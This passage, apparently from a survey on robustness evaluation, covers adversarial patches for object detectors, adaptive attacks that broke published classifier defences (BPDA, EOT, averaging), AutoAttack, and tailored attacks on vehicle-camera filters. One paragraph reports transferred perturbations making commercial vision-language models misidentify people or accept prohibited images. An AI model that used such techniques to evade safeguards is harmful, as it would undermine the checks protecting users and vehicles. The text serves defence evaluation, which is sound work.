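A stored patch is a transferred attack on the defended system, because its designers optimised it against the undefended detector. If the patch fails, the defence may stop patches in general, or only those that were not designed to evade it. LGS, for instance, looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and nothing in the optimisation discouraged these except a general preference for smooth patches. When Zheng and colleagues built attacks against the defences, several defences lost much of their protection.

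A defence can do well on a fixed collection of patches for a superficial reason, as a result from Braunegg and colleagues on APRICOT shows. They trained a detector to find patches as well as ordinary objects, using images into which they had pasted adversarial patches, and it found the printed patches in APRICOT with an AP of 0.943. When they replaced the adversarial patches in training with squares and circles of random noise, which do not fool detectors, the AP was 0.936. The detector had apparently learned to spot colourful, busy shapes, which is what the patches in APRICOT look like. Braunegg and colleagues warned that an attacker could probably evade such a detector by giving patches the colours and textures of natural scenes.

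A failure on stored patches is much easier to interpret than a pass, because a defence that cannot stop a patch made without targeting it is unlikely to stop one designed to beat it.

### Training on the collection

Zheng and colleagues also used APDE to retrain three defences that learn from examples, with 56,400 images for training and 37,600 for testing. Since 56,400 is 94 times 600, they probably split the images by photograph, with the same patches in both sets. Retraining raised AP by about 10 points on average on five attack methods represented in the training data, though part of this gain could come from the defences recognising the same patches in new photographs.

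Patches that the researchers kept out of training are a better test. The table shows the AP on two such types, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, which other researchers designed for clothing.

| Defence | AdvCloak, before | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before | AdvTshirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17 | 71.29 | 34.27 | 64.47 |
| Adyolo | 18.29 | 22.36 | 8.19 | 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 | 73.16 | 50.21 | 70.89 |

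The average gain here was about 29 points, larger than on the familiar types, partly because the starting scores were so low. The defences had clearly learned more than a list of individual patches. But the two types contain only three patches, which the researchers had made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, and the training data contained many other patches for the same detectors. All of them work by lowering the detector's confidence that a person is present. Adyolo gained only 4 points on AdvCloak, so the benefit varied even within this small test.

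Results depended heavily on the training collection. SAC reached 63.19 on AdvCloak after training on GAP, close to its result with APDE. NAPGuard, whose developers originally trained it on GAP, fell from 52.21 to 43.85 after training on APRICOT. APRICOT's patches create false objects, so they may have taught NAPGuard little about patches that hide people.

The most plausible explanation is that a varied collection teaches a defence to recognise a wider family of patches. This helps against an attacker who reuses published methods, but it does not show that the defence would withstand a patch optimised against the retrained version, because the test included no such patches. Mintun and colleagues found a similar problem with corruptions, where training helped most on disturbances that looked like the training data.

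A detector can also learn to use patches as clues, so testers should be suspicious if its score improves under attack. Hingun and colleagues used adversarial training on a detector called DINO, training it on signs with freshly optimised patches. It then missed 9.4% of the signs without a patch but only 1.8% of those with a small one. They suspected that DINO had adapted too closely to particular patches.

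Overlap between collections can distort comparisons even when no defence is trained on the test set itself. Seven of the eight attack methods in GAP also appear in APDE, and the photographs in both collections come from the same two public test sets. NAPGuard's score of 75.94 on APDE may therefore be partly due to training data similar to the test data, an advantage that defences trained on other data did not have.

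### Patches made for another detector

A patch made for one detector can work on another because detectors trained on similar pictures often share weaknesses, but how much of its effect it keeps varies widely. When Braunegg and colleagues inserted their patches digitally, those made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended false object in 50% of images on Faster R-CNN itself, 37% on the detector RetinaNet and 4% on the detector SSD. In photographs of printed patches, the figures were 17%, 5% and 0%.

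Much of the drop in success from digital to printed patches was due to size, since the photographed patches typically filled only 2% of the picture. Among patches that covered less than a tenth of the picture, the printed ones made Faster R-CNN detect the intended object in 15% of images, compared with 7% for the digital ones.

Recent methods transfer better. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised each patch on one detector, using everyday photographs. They enlarged the frame of about half the photographs so that people filled less of the picture, as they do in driving images.

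Cao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if at least one person in the image has no predicted box touching them. The usual scoring also counts a patch as successful if it only breaks the box around a pedestrian into several smaller ones. By the stricter measure, their patch for YOLOv2 succeeded in 71% of images on YOLOv2, 47% on Faster R-CNN and 31% on YOLOv4. The T-SEA patch succeeded in 67%, 26% and 23%, respectively. Across seven sets of driving images, Cao and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch averaged 48% and the T-SEA patch 36%.

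These rates still favor the attacker because the researchers put the patch on every person in the image and counted a single missed person as a success. This makes success easier in crowded scenes.

Covering part of an object with anything makes it harder to detect, so a test of transfer needs a harmless patch for comparison. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used plain white patches for this in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They also optimised patches on pairs of detectors, so readers can see how each patch did on the third. The scores are mAP on COCO photographs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

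| Detector under test | Plain white patch | Patch optimised on the other two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.75 | 28.15 |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.61 | 33.87 |
| SSD | 52.07 | 32.08 |

The optimised pattern lowered the score by a further 12 to 26 points on a detector that was not used to make it. Zhu and colleagues' headline average of 28.32 is stronger, but it includes the two detectors on which they optimised the patch. They also tested their patches in a driving simulator and as printouts, but gave only example pictures of the results, not success rates. All these tests used research detectors, so they don't show whether the patches would work on cars on sale.

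Transfer was much weaker against adversarially trained detectors. The next table shows the attack success rates that Hingun and colleagues measured with a 25 cm square patch on their simplified set of signs.

| Origin of the patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another detector (best result) | 7.0% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Same detector, one patch per type of sign | 5.1% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
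| Same detector, one patch per individual sign | 16.0% | 28.2% | 2.7% |

Patches made for individual signs on the detector under test were the strongest in every case. Against Faster R-CNN, they succeeded more than twice as often as the best transferred patch, so a collection of stored patches would have missed most of that detector's weakness.

The search also probably missed the strongest patch. On Faster R-CNN, a patch optimised on another detector outperformed the one optimised on Faster R-CNN for the same type of sign, 7.0% to 5.1%, even though the direct search could in principle have found the transferred patch or a better one. Hingun and colleagues concluded only tentatively that these detectors were robust, and called for more research.

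Collections also become outdated as attack methods improve. APDE includes three variants of T-SEA, but a newer method by Cao and colleagues was nearly twice as successful as T-SEA when a patch made for YOLOv2 was used against Faster R-CNN. Stopping the patches in APDE does not test a defence against that method.

### Comparing defences and checking updates

Fixed collections make defences easier to compare. Before APDE, researchers tested their defences with different attacks, patch sizes and positions, so a reader could not tell whether one defence was better or had faced easier patches. Tests with printed patches are even harder to compare, since the printer, light, distance and angle differ from one study to the next. With stored images, anyone can repeat a test exactly and check a published score.

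Stored images also help developers find faults that a software update has introduced. Suppose the old version of a detector finds the person in 900 of 1,000 patched images and the new version in 910. The new version may have fixed 50 failures and introduced 40 new ones. Because both versions were tested on the same images, the developer can look at those 40 and check whether they have something in common, such as poor light or a particular patch.

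Improvements after an update are less informative. Stored patches that the developer optimised on the old version become transferred attacks once the detector is retrained, and they may lose much of their effect even if the new version is just as easy to attack. Cao and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch, for example, lost more than half of its success rate on YOLOv4, a later detector in the same series. To learn whether an update has made a detector more robust, the developer has to optimise new patches on the new version.

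## Image-classifier defences that passed their tests and were then broken

Most of what researchers know about attacks on finished defences comes from image classifiers, because developers publish their defences and other researchers then try to break them. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups built new attacks on published defences that had passed their developers' tests, and often cut a defence's accuracy to almost nothing.

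Most of the experiments used the standard image sets MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of ten kinds of object, 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The attacker could usually change every colour value, typically by up to 8 of 255 levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vehicle cameras record larger and more varied scenes, but testers of vehicle perception can make the same mistakes, and defences against patches have failed in the same way.

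### Ten detection methods evaded in 2017

By 2017 no defence had reliably made classifiers label attacked images correctly, so some developers tried to detect and reject those images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten of these detection methods. They considered an attacker who does not know the method exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows which method is in use but not its trained weights.

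One method trained a second network to label images as natural or attacked. On MNIST, it was 98% accurate against the attacker who did not know about it. To build an attack with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the second network into a single function. Let $Z_i(x)$ be the classifier's score for class $i$, and let $D(x)$ be the output of the second network, which is positive when it labels the image as attacked. They added an extra class, "attacked", with the score

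$$\left(D(x)+1\right)\cdot\max_i Z_i(x).$$

Suppose the highest class score is 8. If $D(x)=0.5$, the extra class scores 12, so the system rejects the image. If $D(x)=-0.25$, the extra class scores 6 and the system keeps the classifier's answer. An ordinary attack that makes a wrong class score highest in this merged function therefore both fools the classifier and evades detection. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average change of 2.31 on the distance measure used, compared with 2.05 for a network without the defence.

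Some defences had passed their tests only because the original attacks were weak. One examined the classifier's internal layers and caught 99% of images made with two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the defence, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of natural images.

Another method used principal component analysis to detect attacked MNIST digits, which differed from natural ones in components that natural digits hardly use. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the images, where natural digits are almost always black and the attacks had left faint marks. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10, so the method depended on a quirk of MNIST. The detector that learned to spot the colourful shapes in APRICOT had a similar weakness.

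Carlini and Wagner also attacked a defence that runs each image through the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. They first used a merged function like the one above, but the defence still caught 60% of the attacked images. The measure of variation used the network's probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so the attack could not balance evading detection against keeping the change small. They then chose a different objective, and the defence failed. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly reported that the defence withstood an attacker with full knowledge.

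All ten methods failed. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. Keeping the weights secret did not help much either. One method added an "attacked" class to the classifier, and 98% of the images that fooled a copy trained on separate data also fooled the original.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical proofs. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. The team's new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the threat models the developers had chosen.

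| Defence | What it does | Images | Limit on the change | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags images by their distance from neighbouring ones | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0.005 (average) | 0% |
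| Stochastic activation pruning | randomly switches off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | MNIST | 0.005 (average) | 55% |
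| Adversarial training | trains the network on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | also trains on images that fooled an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

The limit is the largest change allowed to any colour value, except in the two rows marked "average", where it is the root-mean-square change over the whole image. For defences that developers had combined with adversarial training, the table gives the accuracy of the defence alone. All but the last two defences in the table relied on obfuscated gradients. The image sets and limits differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

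The developers had reported much higher accuracy: 50% for thermometer encoding alone, 46% for PixelDefend, 32.8% for random resizing and over 60% for the strongest input transformations. The developers of local intrinsic dimensionality told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence, although their own attempts to evade it had failed.

### A stand-in for the step without a gradient

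Athalye and colleagues divided obfuscated gradients into three kinds and found a way to overcome each. They call a gradient shattered if it does not exist or is wrong, usually because the defence contains a step such as rounding.

Suppose an input is a single number $x$, and the defence rounds it to one decimal before the model computes the score

$$s(x)=0.55-\text{round}(x).$$

A positive score means the answer is right. At $x=0.42$, the rounded value is 0.4 and the score is 0.15. Moving $x$ to 0.41 or 0.43 changes neither, so the true gradient is zero and the attack stalls, even though larger values of $x$ would produce a wrong answer.

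The remedy is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A neural network computes its output in a forward pass and the gradient in a backward pass. The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass, but in the backward pass treats it as if it left the number unchanged. The gradient of the score is then −1, so increasing $x$ should lower the score. With steps of 0.1, the attack proceeds as follows.

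| Step | $x$ | Rounded value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.6 | −0.05 |

The attack has succeeded, provided the threat model allows a change of 0.2.

The forward pass has to use the real rounding step. If the score were 0.53 minus the rounded value, an attacker who ignored the rounding might stop at $x=0.54$, where the simplified score is −0.01 and the attack appears to have worked. The real system would round to 0.5 and give a score of 0.03, which is still the right answer. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the difficult step in both passes, rather than only in the backward pass, was useless against one defence and far less effective against another.

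Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns a value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Every value between 0.61 and 0.69 gives the same code, so small changes within that range have no effect. The defence's developers had built their own attack for such codes, which left accuracy at 50%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to zero by replacing the encoding's step function with a smooth ramp on the backward pass.

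### Averages for random defences

Defences that act at random produce stochastic gradients, which differ each time the attacker computes them. For example, five runs on the same image might give the values +0.9, −0.7, +0.5, −0.4 and +0.2 for one pixel. An attacker who uses a single run would move the pixel in the wrong direction two times out of five. The average, +0.1, gives the direction that usually raises the loss.

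Expectation over Transformation (EOT) does this at every step of the attack. For a model $f$ and random changes $t$, the attacker estimates

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x)),$$

where $k$ is the number of runs. Ten runs gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning, whose developers had tested it only with attacks that took a single step.

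The developers of random resizing tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues made it possible by averaging over random samples, and accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

### A change of variables for long calculations

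Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence processes an image in many rounds. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, less than one part in $10^{15}$ remains. If each round doubles it, it grows by a factor of about $10^{15}$. In either case, the gradient doesn't give the attacker a usable direction.

The remedy is a change of variables. Suppose a defence uses hundreds of small steps to move every input to the nearest point on a circle, and only then classifies it. Instead of computing a gradient through all those steps, the attacker can describe points on the circle by their angle $z$ and search over $z$. Every candidate already lies on the circle, so the defence leaves it where it is. In general, if $g$ is the defence, the attacker looks for a smooth function $h$ with

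$$g(h(z))=h(z)\quad\text{for every } z$$

and attacks the classifier on $h(z)$.

Athalye and colleagues applied this idea to Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator. They found images that the generator could produce and the classifier mislabelled, so a perfect version of the defence would have passed them on unchanged. The real version makes small errors when it reproduces images, and these disrupted the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, which is why the table shows 55%. The defence was stronger in practice than in theory only because of these errors, which an attacker might learn to work around.

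### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training held up best in the 2018 study. It trains a network on attacked images, with new attacks as the network changes. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after the worst change $\delta$ within a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

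Here $\ell$ is the loss, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. Developers cannot compute the inner maximum exactly, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly steps along the gradient, bringing the image back within the limit after each step.

Adversarial training leaves the gradient usable. Attacks made the network mislabel more than half of the images, which showed that the search was working but did not refute the accuracy its developers had claimed. Athalye and colleagues also noted that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others, so a network trained on small changes to every pixel may remain weak against patches.

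Adding another defence to adversarial training sometimes made the network less robust. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The network had been trained against the paper's own weak attack, so its training never included the images that would fool it.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a defence is hiding its gradient:

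- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many. The longer search should find at least as much, so it is probably stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- Attacks with no limit on the change fail on some images. An attacker who may replace the whole image should always succeed.
- Random sampling finds successful changes that the gradient attack misses.
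- A larger limit does not make attacks more successful.

In its developers' tests, thermometer encoding with adversarial training was 80% accurate under a white-box attack but only 67% accurate on images made to fool a different network. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the network and should do more damage, so the result was a sign that theirs was too weak.

A system can pass a white-box test merely because its gradient is useless, and a black-box attack may then work better. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) therefore tested nine defences against attackers who had no access to the defences' weights. In the adaptive version, the attacker sends training images to the defended system, records its answers, trains a copy on them and attacks the copy. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

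Developers soon began to use the five signs as a checklist, arguing that a defence with none of them was not hiding its gradient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found that Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network, did hide its gradient, although its developers had reported that it showed none of the signs.

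On 100 classes of ImageNet, an adversarially trained network without the noise was 50.94% accurate under a ten-step attack, and one version with the noise was 60.38% accurate. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 runs, the accuracy of the version with the noise fell to 42.62%, below that of the network without it, so the noise had made the network easier to attack. Several other versions, and a network of a different design, showed the same reversal under the ten-step attack.

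The checklist probably missed this defence because the noise weakened every gradient attack without changing their ranking. The ten-step attack still did better than the one-step attack, which left an accuracy of 72.68%, so the first sign was absent. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged attacks to the checklist, but warn that this may still miss some cases. Athalye and colleagues never presented the five signs as complete.

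### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 developers knew this history, and most included an adaptive attack in their tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and weakened all of them. They write that developers had tested almost all of these defences against adaptive attacks, but their case studies describe three that had not been tested this way. Twelve of the thirteen development teams replied and confirmed the results.

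The table shows six of the defences on CIFAR-10. The limit was about 0.031, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | combines networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | under 5% |
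| Ensemble diversity | averages networks trained to disagree on the wrong answers | 48% | 0% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | blends the input with other images | about 57% | 44% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | trains one detection network per class | 55% | 37% |

The networks in the last three rows kept some robustness, but most or all of it came from adversarial training. Mixup inference used an adversarially trained network that scored 42.5% by itself, so the blending added almost nothing. The researchers say they chose the defences before knowing the results. However, they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so thirteen failures out of thirteen do not give a failure rate for defences in general.

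#### Reused attacks

Developers often tested a defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without checking that it suited the new defence. The ME-Net evaluation used BPDA, which had defeated similar defences, to get past the reconstruction step. But ME-Net also deletes pixels at random, and the attack did not average over this randomness at each step. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 random deletions, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%.

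Averaging does not help an attack that optimises the wrong objective. *The Odds are Odd* proposes a defence that adds noise to an image and checks how the class scores change. It catches attacked images that only just fool the classifier, because noise easily changes the answer, and those on which the classifier is abnormally confident. Standard attacks produce one kind or the other. The developers added averaging to a standard attack, but the classifier was still abnormally confident on the resulting images.

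Tramèr and colleagues instead took a natural image of another class and changed the attacked image until the classifier gave both images almost the same scores. The defence caught 17% of these attacks, compared with the 71.4% of attacks its developers had credited it with catching. After the researchers added averaging to the attack's objective, the defence caught none.

#### Objectives that did not measure success

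An attack algorithm raises whatever number the tester chooses, and that number may be a poor measure of success. The last defence in the table has a separate detection network for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 2 and the best wrong class scores 1. If a change to the image adds 5 to both, the attack's objective rises from 1 to 6, but the defence still picks the right class, which now scores 7.

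Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, raising its score relative to the highest score among the other classes. Repeating this for every wrong class and keeping the best result lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%.

To test another defence, its developers used an attack that combined four objectives in one formula. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one objective would dominate and the attack would largely ignore the other three. They instead used a simple search between the original image and a strongly attacked version of it to find a point that passed both of the defence's checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero, and the defence detected none of the attacked images.

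#### Parts of the defence left out

Some tests did not attack the whole system. One defence compresses each image before classifying it. Its developers built attacked images for the classifier alone and showed that compression repaired them, so these were transferred attacks, like the stored patches in APDE. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and the classifier together and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 in earlier work on an undefended network.

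The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately makes the network's gradient useless to attackers. Its black-box test used attacks made for a separately trained copy of the network, and the defence withstood many of them. But such attacks often fail because two networks of the same design can differ greatly inside. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defended network directly, averaging its gradient over 20,000 small random changes to each image. This revealed the overall slope that jumps in the network's output had hidden.

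#### Searches that stopped too early

The original evaluation of ensemble diversity used many attacks, but several were nearly identical and ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues left the defence unchanged and improved the search for adversarial examples.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
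| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different type of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

The added attack starts with a badly distorted image that the network already misclassifies and moves it back towards the original. It succeeded on images where the usual search, which starts near the original, had failed.

The implementation of the error-correcting codes defence applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms that should largely have cancelled out, but rounding errors made the gradient unreliable. The defence still had nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image uniformly grey. The developers took the shape of its accuracy curve as evidence that the gradient was sound, although the result matches one of the five warning signs.

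### Standard collections of attacks

Adaptive testing depends on the tester's skill, and developers have little incentive to break their own defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the defence as failing on that image if any of them succeeds. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients.

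The two versions of PGD use different objectives, because the usual one, cross-entropy, can fail on overconfident networks. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 2 and 1. Multiplying all of them by 100 leaves the answer unchanged, but the probability of the top class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

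$$-\frac{10-2}{10-1}=-\frac{1000-200}{1000-100}\approx-0.89$$

Multiplying the scores has no effect on the new objective. For one CIFAR-10 defence, this reduced accuracy from 89.5% under the attack using cross-entropy to 0% under the attack using the new objective.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, an attack program with fixed settings, on 49 published models that had no random components. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

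*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It excludes defences that have zero gradients, act at random or run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard test measures them reliably. These three types are close to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable. The leaderboard's designers invite others to submit tailored attacks, and it lists the best-known accuracy beside AutoAttack's figure. For the top model at the time, the two were almost equal, at 66.56% and 66.58% respectively.

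Tramèr and colleagues objected that no automated tool can fully evaluate a defence. Four of the thirteen defences they tested had also been tested with AutoAttack, which only partly broke two that they broke completely. For example, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 18.5%, while their own attack reduced it to 0.16%. AutoAttack also cannot directly test defences that reject suspicious images, because it was built for systems that always give an answer.

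Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. This is a strong argument against relying on any fixed collection of attacks, because developers who know the collection can end up designing for it, even without meaning to. It is weaker support for their claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because a program could in principle examine each defence and design a new attack for it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) takes a step in that direction with a program that assembles a collection automatically. But the program uses AutoAttack's own attacks as building blocks, so it does not work out which part of a defence to target, as Tramèr and colleagues did by hand.

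AutoAttack is a stronger test than a collection of stored patches because it optimises new changes to the input against the model being tested. But it uses the same methods and objectives for every model, so it can miss a weakness that only a tailored attack would find. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of robustness for a plain adversarially trained network than for one with unusual added components, where earlier evaluations most often went wrong.

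### Results in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy under attack has improved considerably since 2018, mainly through better adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, one of the original adversarially trained networks classified 44% of images correctly under AutoAttack. The leading model reached about 67% in 2021. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 RobustBench models for this setting, the best of which reaches 75.28%. That model classifies 93.6% of unperturbed images correctly, so the attacks still cause errors on nearly a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. None of the 98 models is more recent than 2024.

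Bunzel also found that the robust models were less accurate on ordinary images. On undisturbed CIFAR-10 images, they averaged 7.6 percentage points below normally trained networks of the same or similar design. On ImageNet, where the limit was only 4/255, 30 robust models were 8.5 points less accurate than their normally trained counterparts and averaged 47% accuracy under attack. For a vehicle, such a loss would mean more errors in everyday driving in exchange for protection against rare attackers.

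Commercial systems may have much less protection than the research models on a leaderboard. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked current commercial models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used ordinary PGD on public models to find small changes to images, then showed the altered images to the commercial models. Across hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept prohibited images, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and the task. They did not test added defences, so their results don't show whether a known defence would have helped.

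## Tailored attacks on defences for vehicle cameras and LiDAR

Developers have tried to protect vehicle cameras and LiDAR with methods that had already failed for image classifiers, such as filters that clean the input and extra models that look for signs of an attack. The clearest evidence about these defences comes from researchers who tested the same defence against both a standard attack and one designed to defeat it. The gap between the two results shows how much of the protection depended on the attacker ignoring the defence.

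### Two patch filters for image classifiers

Local gradient smoothing (LGS), one of the defences in the APDE comparison, began as a filter for image classifiers. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, started from the observation that pixel values change abruptly inside adversarial patches. Their filter measures how sharply the brightness changes around each pixel and scales the result to a value $g$ between 0 and 1. This gradient describes the picture itself and is separate from the gradient of the loss. The filter then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, sets $g$ to zero in blocks where it averages 0.1 or less, and darkens the remaining pixels:

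$$T(x)=x\cdot\left(1-\lambda\, g(x)\right)$$

With $\lambda=2.3$, a pixel with $g=0.3$ drops in brightness from 0.8 to about 0.25, and any pixel with $g$ above 0.44 turns black. A clear sky stays unchanged, while a busy patch loses most of its pattern.

Naseer and colleagues tested the LGS filter on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A patch of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture, cut the classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and the filter restored it to 70.9%. They also ran BPDA, an attack that replaces a difficult step with a simple stand-in to compute the gradient, and reported that LGS resisted it better than the other filters they compared.

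Digital watermarking, a defence Hayes proposed in 2018, masks the region of an image where the pixels with the largest loss gradients are densest. A patch that fools a classifier usually dominates its decision, so these pixels lie close together inside the patch. Hayes reported an accuracy of 63% on 400 images with patches of 42 by 42 pixels.

Masking the most influential region lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, because that region usually contains the object. In the larger test by Naseer and colleagues, the digital watermarking defence lowered accuracy on undisturbed photographs from 75.6% to 52.8%. With this defence, the classifier was more accurate on photographs containing a patch (67.7%) than on those without one.

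Chiang and colleagues then attacked both filters with patches optimised against the filter and the classifier together. They used the same classifiers as the developers and, like them, placed the patches in the corners of the image, away from the main object. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

| Patch size (pixels) | LGS, standard attack | LGS, tailored attack | Watermarking, standard attack | Watermarking, tailored attack |
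|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The attack on LGS succeeded because most of the filter's calculation is differentiable. The decision to darken a block is all-or-nothing, but the amount of darkening changes smoothly with the pixel values. Chiang and colleagues computed the loss gradient through this smoothing step, so their search could account for how the filter would treat each change to the patch. A pattern can survive the filter either by being gentle enough to keep the block averages below 0.1 or by still misleading the classifier after darkening. A standard attack is not optimised to find either kind of pattern.

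This probably also explains why LGS had withstood BPDA. BPDA used a stand-in that treated the filter as if it left the image unchanged, which discarded the information about which patterns the filter would darken. The same simple stand-in was enough against digital watermarking, whose masking step has no useful gradient.

### Patches built for a defended object detector

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues attacked LGS in a similar way, this time as a defence for an object detector. They first tested LGS and other defences on stored patches, then built attacks with full knowledge of how each defence works. LGS failed once the attack's objective also rewarded smooth patches. SAC, which uses a segmentation network to outline the patch, was also easily defeated. Of the four defences that find patches with a trained network, only PAD kept most of its protection. DIFFender held up better than NutNet,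 and Zmask and Jedi also held up.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the success of PAD and DIFFender to the difficulty of optimising an attack against them. PAD uses the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose segmentation network, and differences in meaning between parts of the image, so useful gradients are hard to obtain. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, an image generator that adds random noise to an image and removes it step by step, and this randomness disrupts the search for an adversarial patch.

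These explanations fit a robust defence, but they also fit gradient masking, where successful patches exist but the search misses them. An attack on DIFFender should average over its randomness, as the attack that defeated random resizing did in 2018. DIFFender's many denoising steps also resemble the long calculations that Athalye and colleagues bypassed with a change of variables. For PAD, an attacker could try replacing the Segment Anything Model with a smaller network on the backward pass.

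A tester could separate the two explanations by gradually giving the attack more steps and more runs per step until the AP stops falling. If the AP levels off well above the undefended score, and different kinds of attack level off at about the same place, masking becomes less likely. This test is slow to run on slow defences. At PAD's 30 seconds per image, a 1,000-step search using one image per step would take more than eight hours. A tester with a fixed amount of computing time will therefore tend to run a weaker attack on a slow defence than on a fast one, which makes the slow one look better.

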